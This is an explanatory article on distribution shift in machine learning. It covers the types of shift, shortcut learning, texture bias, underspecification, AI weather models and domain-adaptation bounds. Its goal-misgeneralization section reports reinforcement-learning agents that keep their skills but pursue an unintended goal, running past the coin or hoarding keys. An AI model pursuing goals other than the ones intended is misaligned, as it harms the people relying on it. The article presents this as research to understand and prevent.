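# Distribution shift in machine learning: how models fail on changed inputs, and what can be done

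## What distribution shift is and how its forms are classified

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital might replace its scanners, or a recession might change how a bank's customers repay their loans. A model trained on the older records would keep returning predictions, but more of them would be wrong. Many authors call this "dataset shift" instead. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) traces that term to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues and lists several alternatives, including "fracture points" and "changes of classification".

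A chest X-ray classifier, for example, takes an X-ray x as input and predicts its label y, which is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise.

### Training data, test data and data in use

Developers begin with a collection of labelled films. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this the development data and describe how it is usually split. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to monitor training and catch overfitting, and the held-out test set to measure performance on unseen films once training is over. Deployment data are the films that arrive once the system is in clinical use. They come without labels, which makes it difficult or impossible to tell how often the model is right.

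Write P for the distribution behind the development data and Q for the distribution in use. Let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 when the model f gets a film wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The expected error of f under P is then

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, because nobody has all of P. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on the training set in its place, and the average loss on the test set gives an estimate of it for the finished model. The whole procedure rests on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): every film, in training, in testing and in use, comes independently from one and the same distribution. If that holds, the held-out score is a good guide, and its precision is easy to work out. With 10,000 test films and an error of 5%,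 the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), about 0.2 percentage points. (Even this requires a fresh test set. Castro and colleagues note that developers often reuse theirs over many rounds, so that information leaks from it into training and the score becomes too optimistic.)

The calculation does not involve Q. A footnote in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which the inputs of a two-class task stay the same but the probability of each label becomes one minus its old value. A classifier with 95% accuracy under P then has 5% under Q. This case is contrived, but milder shifts can reduce accuracy as much. Suppose that what each film indicates stays the same, but the classifier misreads the film of every patient with a pacemaker. If such patients make up 5% of the test set and the classifier gets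 everyone else right, it still scores 95%. On a cardiac ward that sends it only films of patients with pacemakers, its accuracy is zero. A test set of a million films from P would shrink the 0.2 points further but would not reveal either drop in accuracy.

A held-out score is therefore evidence about performance on Q only if we assume that Q resembles P in some way. Castro and colleagues write that if the mismatch is unlimited, learning from the training set is arguably pointless. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) agrees that no model can generalize to test data that bears no resemblance to its training data, and adds that a single model will struggle to handle even all the solvable shifts at once. Researchers classify shifts because each type specifies what stays the same between P and Q, which is all a method can rely on.

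### Covariate, label and concept shift

The oldest and most common classification starts from the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

Here p(x) describes which films turn up, p(y) how common pneumonia is, p(y|x) how likely pneumonia is given a particular film, and p(x|y) what the films of ill and healthy patients look like. With q for the distribution in use, the standard types are:

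- covariate shift: p(x) p(y|x) becomes q(x) p(y|x)
- label shift: p(y) p(x|y) becomes q(y) p(x|y)
- concept shift: p(x) p(y|x) becomes p(x) q(y|x)

Covariate shift is named after "covariate", the statisticians' word for an input feature. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls it common in medical imaging, where scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations all vary. Suppose the X-ray classifier moves to a second hospital with older patients. Any given film still implies the same probability of pneumonia, but the mix of films is different. A correct rule for reading films would remain correct, but the classifier has learned only an approximation, which is close only where it had plenty of training films. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal, that is, any that does not make the best possible prediction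 for every input. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, gives another reason for the harm: only some of the features in x may have a stable relation to the label, while the others are shortcuts that predict it only in the training data.

Label shift, also called prevalence shift or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each class is, while the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of pneumonia cases on X-rays and correctly clear 90% of healthy patients. In a development set of 1,000 patients, half of them ill, it flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. Among 1,000 patients at a screening clinic where 5% are ill, it flags 45 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 32% of its alarms are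 right, even though its accuracy is still 90%.

So p(y|x) has changed, even though this is not concept shift. Bayes' rule shows how:

q(y|x) is proportional to p(y|x) × q(y) / p(y).

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates these side effects and finds that under label shift, p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) all change, while only p(x|y) stays the same. The types of shift differ in which factor stays the same. If an epidemiological study supplies the new frequency q(y), developers can also use the formula to correct the model's output probabilities without collecting any new images.

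Concept shift cannot be corrected in this way. Castro and colleagues describe an international project in which some centres use slightly different grading scales, or employ trainees where others employ senior radiologists, so the same image would get different labels at different centres. They see no clear solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again. In credit scoring, the usual example is a sudden change in the economy or in lending policy, after which the same application carries a different risk. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest type to handle, because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

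The type of shift to expect depends partly on the causal relationship between inputs and labels. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats covariate shift as the natural assumption when the input x causes the label y. To test for this, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray would have been, so the image causes the label, and the shifts to look out for are changes in the population or in labelling habits. A laboratory result would not, because the disease causes both the result and the shadow on the film. In that case, the likelier changes are in how common the disease is or how it manifests in the body. Two X-ray classifiers with identical architecture and films can therefore face different shifts if one uses radiologists' readings as labels and the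 other uses laboratory results. Labels taken from written radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may also have seen the blood tests.

Real shifts usually combine several forms. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) trained on one public collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, tested on another, ChestX-ray14, and reports that both equipment and population changed between them. A fourth formula describes a frequent mixture called sub-population shift, in which the data consist of several groups, such as inpatients and outpatients, whose internal distributions stay the same while their proportions change: Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) becomes Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that methods that offset a change of scanner will fail when the change is in prevalence, and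 argues that detecting a shift is therefore not enough without identifying its type.

### Perturbation, domain and modality shift

An engineer looking at incoming films can see that they are noisier, that they come from another hospital, or that they have been replaced by another kind of data, but cannot see p(y|x). *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, classifies shifts along these lines as perturbation shift, domain shift and modality shift.

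In perturbation shift, the model receives the same input in altered form, such as a film with sensor noise, blur or compression damage, a sentence with typing errors, or an image in which an attacker has changed a few well-chosen pixels. In domain shift, the input is of the same type but comes from a different source, such as another hospital, country, camera or year. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the simple example of a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then has to classify cartoons. In modality shift, the type of input changes. One type may go missing, a new one may appear, or the same content may arrive in another form, as when a spoken question replaces a typed one.

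This is one author's arrangement and no standard. In *Dr Zhuo Huang*, his profile page at the University of Adelaide, Huang sorts his own work on the subject differently, by supervision, corruption and modality. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, propose four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Piratla uses "covariate shift" and "domain shift" as synonyms, which would erase the difference between the two classifications altogether. They are better kept apart, because they cross. For the X-ray classifier:

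| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perturbation** | Mild sensor noise appears on the films | Motion blur appears on bedside films, from a ward where more patients are ill | Heavy compression erases faint shadows, so a clear-looking film more often belongs to an ill patient |
| **Domain** | A second hospital has older patients | In an epidemic winter more patients are ill, and the disease looks the same | Radiologists at a second hospital count faint shadows as pneumonia |
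| **Modality** | CT slices (cross-sectional scans) replace films | CT slices replace films, and only patients already under suspicion get a scan | CT slices replace films, and the diagnosis now includes changes too small to show on a film |

Some of these cells fit the formulas poorly. Label shift in the strict sense leaves the appearance of each class unchanged, so only the epidemic winter is a clean case. The other two entries in that column combine a change in prevalence with blur or a new kind of scan, which changes how each class looks. The top row contains corrupted images, which *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) classifies as a change in p(x) with p(y|x) intact. That is reasonable as long as the evidence survives the corruption. Once compression has removed the shadow, the image no longer supports the same diagnosis, and even a robust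 model cannot recover the lost evidence. For CT slices under covariate shift, calling p(y|x) "unchanged" means little, because the training films never determined its value for a CT slice.

The boundaries between the rows are also blurred, and the standard example is a new scanner. According to *RadEdit* (2023), a change of scanner or imaging protocol affects resolution, contrast, patient positioning and the markings on the image. A filter applied to the old films could imitate the new resolution and contrast, so the change looks like a perturbation. But it also looks like a change of domain, because positioning and markings depend on a hospital's equipment and habits, and a simple filter would not recreate them. Piratla defines a domain as a group of inputs that share underlying factors, but says the term only makes sense relative to an application. For chest X-rays, he would let hospitals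 with the same scanning device form one domain. Castro and colleagues use a different category, "acquisition shift", which covers scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol and even modality, because all of these change how the image records the patient's anatomy but not the anatomy itself. The choice matters mostly because it affects what developers do next. Those who regard the scanner as a perturbation will simulate it during training, while those who regard it as a domain will collect films from more hospitals.

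Infrared images can also be classified as either a new domain or a new modality. A thermal camera produces a grid of pixels with recognizable outlines of people and cars, and a network built for photographs can process it with little or no adjustment. In that sense infrared is another domain, though perhaps further from daylight photographs than cartoons are. But the pixels record emitted heat rather than reflected light, so colour is missing and a parked car looks different once its engine has cooled. Someone who defines the type of input by the physical quantity the sensor measures will therefore call infrared a new modality. Both usages are defensible, so a reader comparing two results on "modality shift" has to check which one each study follows.

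### Out of which distribution?

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as a reference dataset, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. Whether data are OOD therefore depends on the reference. For example, ChestX-ray14 is OOD relative to CheXpert but would be in-distribution for a model trained on ChestX-ray14.

Writers often use "OOD" without stating the reference distribution, or mean different things by the term. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, report finding no formal definition in earlier work, including the seminal papers, and supply one. They call a distribution OOD relative to a reference if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the reference has practically none. A picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals. Films from two hospitals would not meet this strict condition, because their distributions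 differ but overlap heavily. Zhang and colleagues also count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier with a "dog" class, because their field, OOD detection, is mainly concerned with inputs that belong to none of the known classes. In most work in that field, "distribution" means the distribution of labels, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) confirms. In robustness research, the same blurry dog is a standard example of an OOD input. Farquhar and Gal worry that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

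Large general-purpose models add a further difficulty because they have no single training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by training stage. Training has K stages, each with its own data distribution D(k): pretraining on a huge body of text or images, supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, post-training, for instance on human preferences between answers, and sometimes final fine-tuning for a particular use. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under D(k), for example if its probability density under D(k) is below a threshold τ(k). It is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD with respect to at least one stage that matters for the task.

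One example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. The pretraining data may include plenty of similar text while the fine-tuning data includes none. If the model fails on this input, the problem is in following the instruction, and more programming knowledge would not help. A definition with a single training distribution cannot describe this case, because the input would have to be either familiar or unfamiliar.

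Wang and colleagues do not say how to set the definition's thresholds or how to decide which stages matter. Their position paper argues more broadly that such models need tools and retrieval to cope with shift. They acknowledge that outsiders often cannot see the data, which is the main practical obstacle. They call a reference distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. Pretraining data are often only partially observable or unobservable, especially for proprietary models, and detection methods that compare an input with training samples then lack the samples they need.

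Evaluators who call a benchmark out-of-distribution (OOD) for a commercial model are guessing if nobody outside the company has examined its pretraining corpus. A benchmark's chest X-rays, for example, may have been on the web for years, so the model may have trained on them. Evaluators can make the claim checkable by defining it against data others can inspect, for instance by stating that the published fine-tuning set contains no X-rays from the benchmark's hospitals.

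## Why trained models fail on changed inputs

Not every shift harms a model. When one does, the cause is usually one of three things. The model may rely on a shortcut that fails in the new conditions. Several rules may fit the training data equally well, so that chance decides which one the model learns. Or the training data may contain nothing comparable to the new inputs. Developers need to know which cause they are facing, because more data fixes some of these failures but not others.

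### Shortcuts

A model can end up with a shortcut even when its training has worked perfectly. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each in the training photographs. The background (pasture or desert) matches the label in 95% of the images. The animal's shape matches it in only 90%, because some animals stand half hidden or face away from the camera. Given the label, the two features are independent. Let b be +1 if the background points to a cow and −1 if it points to a camel, and define s in the same way for the shape. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds in favour of a cow are

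ln[p(cow | b, s) / p(camel | b, s)] = b ln(0.95/0.05) + s ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.94b + 2.20s.

The best possible predictor predicts "cow" when this sum is positive and "camel" when it is negative. The background contributes 2.94 in either direction and the shape only 2.20, so the background always determines the prediction. The shape affects only the predictor's confidence, which is 99.4% when the features agree and 68% when they disagree.

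Now suppose the photographs come from a region where the correlation reverses, so that the background matches the label in only 5% of images:

| Which feature matches the label | Share of training images | Share after the reversal | Best predictor from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 4.5% | Right |
| Background only | 9.5% | 0.5% | Right |
| Shape only | 4.5% | 85.5% | Wrong |
| Neither | 0.5% | 9.5% | Wrong |

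The shortcut predictor's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. A classifier that used only shape would have stayed at 90%, but it would have scored lower than the shortcut predictor on any held-out test from the original source.

The reversal changes p(y|x) as well as p(x), so corrections that assume pure covariate shift or pure label shift do not apply. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between the two situations, reserving "spurious correlation" for a non-causal correlation that changes between training and test, and "selection bias" for training data that do not represent the target population. Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on land and water backgrounds, deliberately includes a spurious correlation. Some chest X-ray classifiers have relied on marks that identify the hospital.

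### Texture and shape in image classifiers

A real network has to extract its features from pixels, and it isn't told how accurate each one is. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of which features image classifiers use. It examines convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which compute features from small patches of an image and combine them layer by layer. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

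Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which applies the texture of one picture to another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shape accounted for 95.9% of people's choices and 22.1% of the classifications by ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

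Models may prefer texture because classifying ImageNet images does not require much knowledge of shape. In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, which cannot combine information across more than a small patch of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. After training on this version, the BagNet reached only 10.0% on it, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on the repainted images also raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 22% to 81%. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

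Later work has disputed whether "texture" is the right word. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the transferred textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, and filled the whole image, including the background. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence that the textured background affected the results. Masking out the texture around the object raised the models' shape scores, although the shape information had not changed.

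Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture by smoothing the image with a filter that preserves edges, and local shape by cutting the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. The table gives accuracy on the original images and the share of it that remained after each cue was suppressed. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNetV2 are newer CNNs, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

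| | Original accuracy | Kept without texture | Kept without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93.2% | 89.7% | 42.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0% | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 94.9% | 75.8% |

The basic ResNet-50 loses a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. With modern training, the same architecture does much better, and CLIP comes close to human performance. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind, that shuffling creates artificial blocks, and that some modern training recipes already include distortions that resemble shuffling, which may inflate the newer models' scores. They also found that the most important cue depends on the field. Networks for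 satellite and aerial images relied most on texture, while networks for medical images relied more on colour.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the original score is a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They also found that ImageNet-trained CNNs, when free to answer with any class, identified the shape in only 4% of the original conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the choice was restricted to a few classes, as in the original scoring, they identified the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. About half of the answers in the restricted test matched neither cue, and the well-known 22% is calculated only from the rest.

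*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) applied a version of the conflict test to networks trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. It found that standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape. Some of the doubts about the test also apply to this result, but it agrees with CLIP's scores in the table.

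The BagNet result is probably the strongest part of the original argument, and it does not depend on the conflict images. Small local patterns are enough to classify most of ImageNet, and older networks relied heavily on them. Whether those patterns count as texture or local shape depends partly on how those terms are defined.

### Underspecification

In the cow example, the background was the better predictor on the training data. Suppose instead that the shape also matches the label in 95% of images, so both features predict the label equally well. One network may rely on the background and another on the shape, and both will score 95% on the test set. After the reversal, the network that relies on the background scores 5%, while the one that relies on the shape still scores 95%.

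D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To test for this, they trained the same architecture repeatedly on the same data and changed only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights, among other things. Fifty ResNet-50 networks had nearly identical accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set, but their accuracy varied much more on corrupted versions of the images, such as pixelated ones. Accuracy varied similarly among networks that detect eye disease from retinal photographs when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

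In Burgert and colleagues' table, EfficientNetV2, CLIP and the modern ResNet-50 also score almost the same on the original images, between 93.1% and 93.6%, but they keep 42%, 76% and 62% of that accuracy, respectively, when local shape is removed. Unlike the gaps in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, this one cannot be explained by chance, because the models differ in architecture and training. But someone choosing a model by its test score still cannot tell which of the three will stay accurate when the inputs change.

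A larger test set from the same source would not help, as in the earlier example of patients with pacemakers. Even if one rule is very slightly better on the training distribution and the sample is large enough to reveal this, that rule may be the shortcut.

### Goal misgeneralization

Underspecification can have stranger effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

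When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles and enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but does not pursue the intended goal. Falling into the first pit would have been an ordinary loss of skill. The reward was also specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

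"Goal" here means only the outcome that the agent's actions reliably bring about. The CoinRun result would also fit an agent that had simply learned to move right. The agents' behaviour in another game in the same paper is harder to explain as a habit of moving in one direction. In that game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every available key was a good policy. In test levels with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys that they did not need.

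A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, because it is more able to achieve that goal. In CoinRun, the failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Adding more of the original levels could not have had this effect, because they rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally.

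### Missing coverage

Sometimes the training data contain no example of what the model must predict. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the historical record. Nobody can test a forecast of a storm that has never happened, so the researchers removed real storms from the training data and tested the model on other storms of the same kind.

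Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then repeats the step from its own output. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They took the data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. They also prepared four datasets for comparison: the full data, one with the same number of samples removed at random but all strong storms kept, and two with strong storms removed only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five datasets and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from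 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms below 970 hPa in ERA5.

The networks trained without strong storms failed to forecast them accurately. As a cyclone approached 988 hPa, its predicted intensification slowed sharply, and the forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, while nearly all forecasts from the networks trained on the full dataset or a randomly reduced one reached Category 5. The randomly reduced dataset was as small as the one without strong storms, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

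The usual scores did not reveal the failure, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones. Wind and pressure should balance in a known way near the centre of a storm, but a failure to learn this law of physics does not explain the poor forecasts. The networks trained on full data violated the balance just as much, and they predicted the strong storms fairly well.

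Storms from elsewhere helped only if they were of the same kind. Networks trained without strong storms in one ocean still predicted intensification there, apparently because they had learned it from the other oceans. In the Western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on full data for 3 of 13 storms. The many low-pressure storms of the middle latitudes, which remained in every dataset, did not make up for the missing storms. They draw their energy from a different process, and their low pressure is much less regularly accompanied by strong wind.

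Sun and colleagues experimented only on FourCastNet, an early model. Newer models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The area around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm. A third, FuXi, predicted the timing correctly but forecast less than 33 mm.

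The training data contained storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues argue that the forecasts succeeded because the models learned from those storms, a process they call translocation. They found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. This conclusion is less certain than the one about cyclones because, due to the cost, they did not retrain the models from scratch without such storms.

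Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at many more events. For 2020 alone they collected 162,751 local heat records, along with tens of thousands of cold and wind records, all beyond the values in the AI models' training data. Over the whole year, the AI models mostly beat HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On the records, HRES was better at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. (Selecting events because they turned out extreme can favour a model that forecasts too many extremes. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on events selected by the forecast, with the same result.)

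Their models each gave a single forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that produce a range of possible outcomes. One of them, FGN, predicted the position of cyclones better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it still tended to underestimate their strongest winds. This fits the earlier findings, because a cyclone's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are common in the training data, while extreme intensity is rare there. Chalumeau and colleagues see signs that the models may capture physical relationships that hold well beyond typical weather, but their results cannot show that the models extrapolate, because they did not remove strong storms from the training data.

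### What more data cures

More data from the same source does not stop a model from learning a shortcut and may make it more likely to. In the original cow example, a learner that chose between background and shape by which made fewer errors on 100 images would pick the background about nine times in ten. With 1,000 images, it would almost always pick the background.

Changing the training data can fix this failure, and a modest change may be enough. If a share λ of the training photographs has random backgrounds, the background matches the label in 0.95 − 0.45λ of all images. This falls below the shape's 0.90 once λ exceeds about 11%. The best predictor then follows the shape and keeps its 90% accuracy after the reversal. If background and shape predict the label equally well, any share of random backgrounds is enough in principle to make shape the better predictor. This is consistent with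 CoinRun, where altering a small number of levels helped. However, developers have to know or guess which correlation to break.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models. When a feature such as colour was correlated with the label, the most consistent gains came from generating new versions of the training images with that feature changed. When some values of the feature were merely rare, pretraining on ImageNet helped most consistently. However, both methods helped somewhat in both situations, and the best choice varied between datasets.

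When training data have gaps in coverage, the obvious answer is to collect more data, provided that the new data include the missing events or others with similar dynamics. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on general weather data and a global database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the cyclone database, so other differences between the systems may also have contributed.

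If a storm is stronger than any on record, there are no examples of it to collect or to give more weight in training. Sun and colleagues think it is more promising to simulate such storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data. However, inserting an artificial cyclone into a realistic global atmosphere without making the forecasts worse is still an open problem.

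## What theory can and cannot guarantee

A network trained on data without strong cyclones might still forecast one correctly, but nobody could have guaranteed this in advance. Every guarantee about new inputs rests on an assumption that links them to the training data. Theorists have worked out which assumptions are enough, but developers cannot check some of them without labels from the setting where they will use the model.

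### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

Suppose a hospital that has treated only adults opens a children's ward, which then supplies 30% of its chest X-rays. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the labels of the children's X-rays, so that any X-ray labeled pneumonia in one world is labeled healthy in the other, and vice versa. The training data contain only adults' X-rays, so they are the same in both worlds, and training returns the same classifier. That classifier gets each child's X-ray wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. Its overall error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or higher.

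*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses a proof of this kind to show that no method that learns only from the training domain can guarantee a low error if some inputs never occur there. A larger training set of adults' films would not change this. Neither would unlabelled films from the new ward, because they look the same in both worlds. Assuming covariate shift does not rule out either world, because the training data do not determine p(y|x) for a child's film.

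*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift is not enough to guarantee accuracy, even when the new inputs closely resemble the old ones. The learner has labelled examples from the training domain and unlabelled examples from the target domain, where the model will be used. In the simplest example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points occur only in training and have label 0, while the even-numbered points occur only in use and have label 1. No point has two different labels, so covariate shift holds. With 1,000 points of each kind, any stretch of the line contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so the two input distributions are almost the same. Yet a model that has seen only zeros will predict 0 everywhere and be wrong on every input in use.

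A more ingenious method would not solve the problem. The even-numbered points could just as well have label 0, and the learner would receive exactly the same data. Whatever it predicts for them, its errors under the two labellings add up to 100%. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues turn this into a theorem: for any method and any sample size, there is a labelling, consistent with the assumptions, that gives an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. They reach the following results for pairs of assumptions:

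| What developers assume | Enough for a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift, and similar inputs in both domains | No |
| Covariate shift, and one classifier that does well in both domains | No |
| Similar inputs, and one classifier that does well in both domains | Yes |

Real labels rarely alternate like this. Two nearly identical X-rays usually have the same diagnosis, and a developer who can rely on that is in a much better position. But covariate shift does not include any assumption about how quickly labels change from one input to the next, so this has to be assumed separately. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of them can be unlabelled examples from the target domain, which are often much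 cheaper than labelled ones.

### A bound on the error in use

The pair of assumptions that works is the basis of the best-known result in this field. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a set H of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all possible settings of a network's weights. For every classifier f in H,

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

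R(f, P) is the error in the training domain, which developers can estimate from an ordinary test set. The divergence d(P, Q) measures how different the inputs look to classifiers in H. For any two of them, g and g′, compare how often they disagree under P and under Q. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two rates:

½ d(P, Q) = max |P[g(x) ≠ g′(x)] − Q[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]|, over all g and g′ in H.

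Finally, λ is the error of the best joint classifier, the smallest value of R(g, P) + R(g, Q) that any single g in H can achieve.

Suppose the X-ray classifier f has an error of 5% at the first hospital, and the rate at which any two classifiers in H disagree differs by at most 15 percentage points between the first and second hospitals. Suppose also that the best joint classifier has an error of 1% at each hospital, so λ is 0.02. Then the error of f at the second hospital is at most 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.22.

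The same numbers show why the bound holds. At the first hospital, f and the best joint classifier can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 5% + 1% = 6% of films. At the second hospital, that share can be up to 15 percentage points higher, or 21%. Wherever f is wrong there, either the joint classifier is also wrong, which happens on at most 1% of films, or the two disagree, so f's error is at most 1% + 21% = 22%. This is an upper limit, and the true error might well be 4%.

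Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a separate classifier to tell which domain an input came from. If the best classifier is wrong on a share e₁ of the films from the first hospital and e₂ of those from the second, half the divergence is 1 − e₁ − e₂. Errors of 42.5% on both would give the 0.15 in the example. Random guessing gives 0. Perfect separation gives 1, and at that value the bound is useless. Finding the best domain classifier usually takes too much computation, and a poor one makes the domains look more alike than they are. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate, from a simple linear classifier, is only a lower limit on the divergence, whereas the bound requires an upper limit.

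### Why nobody can measure λ without target labels

Developers need labels from the target domain to calculate λ, because it depends on how often the best joint classifier is wrong there. Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough labels, developers would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. Developers could also use the labels to measure the error of f directly, without a bound.

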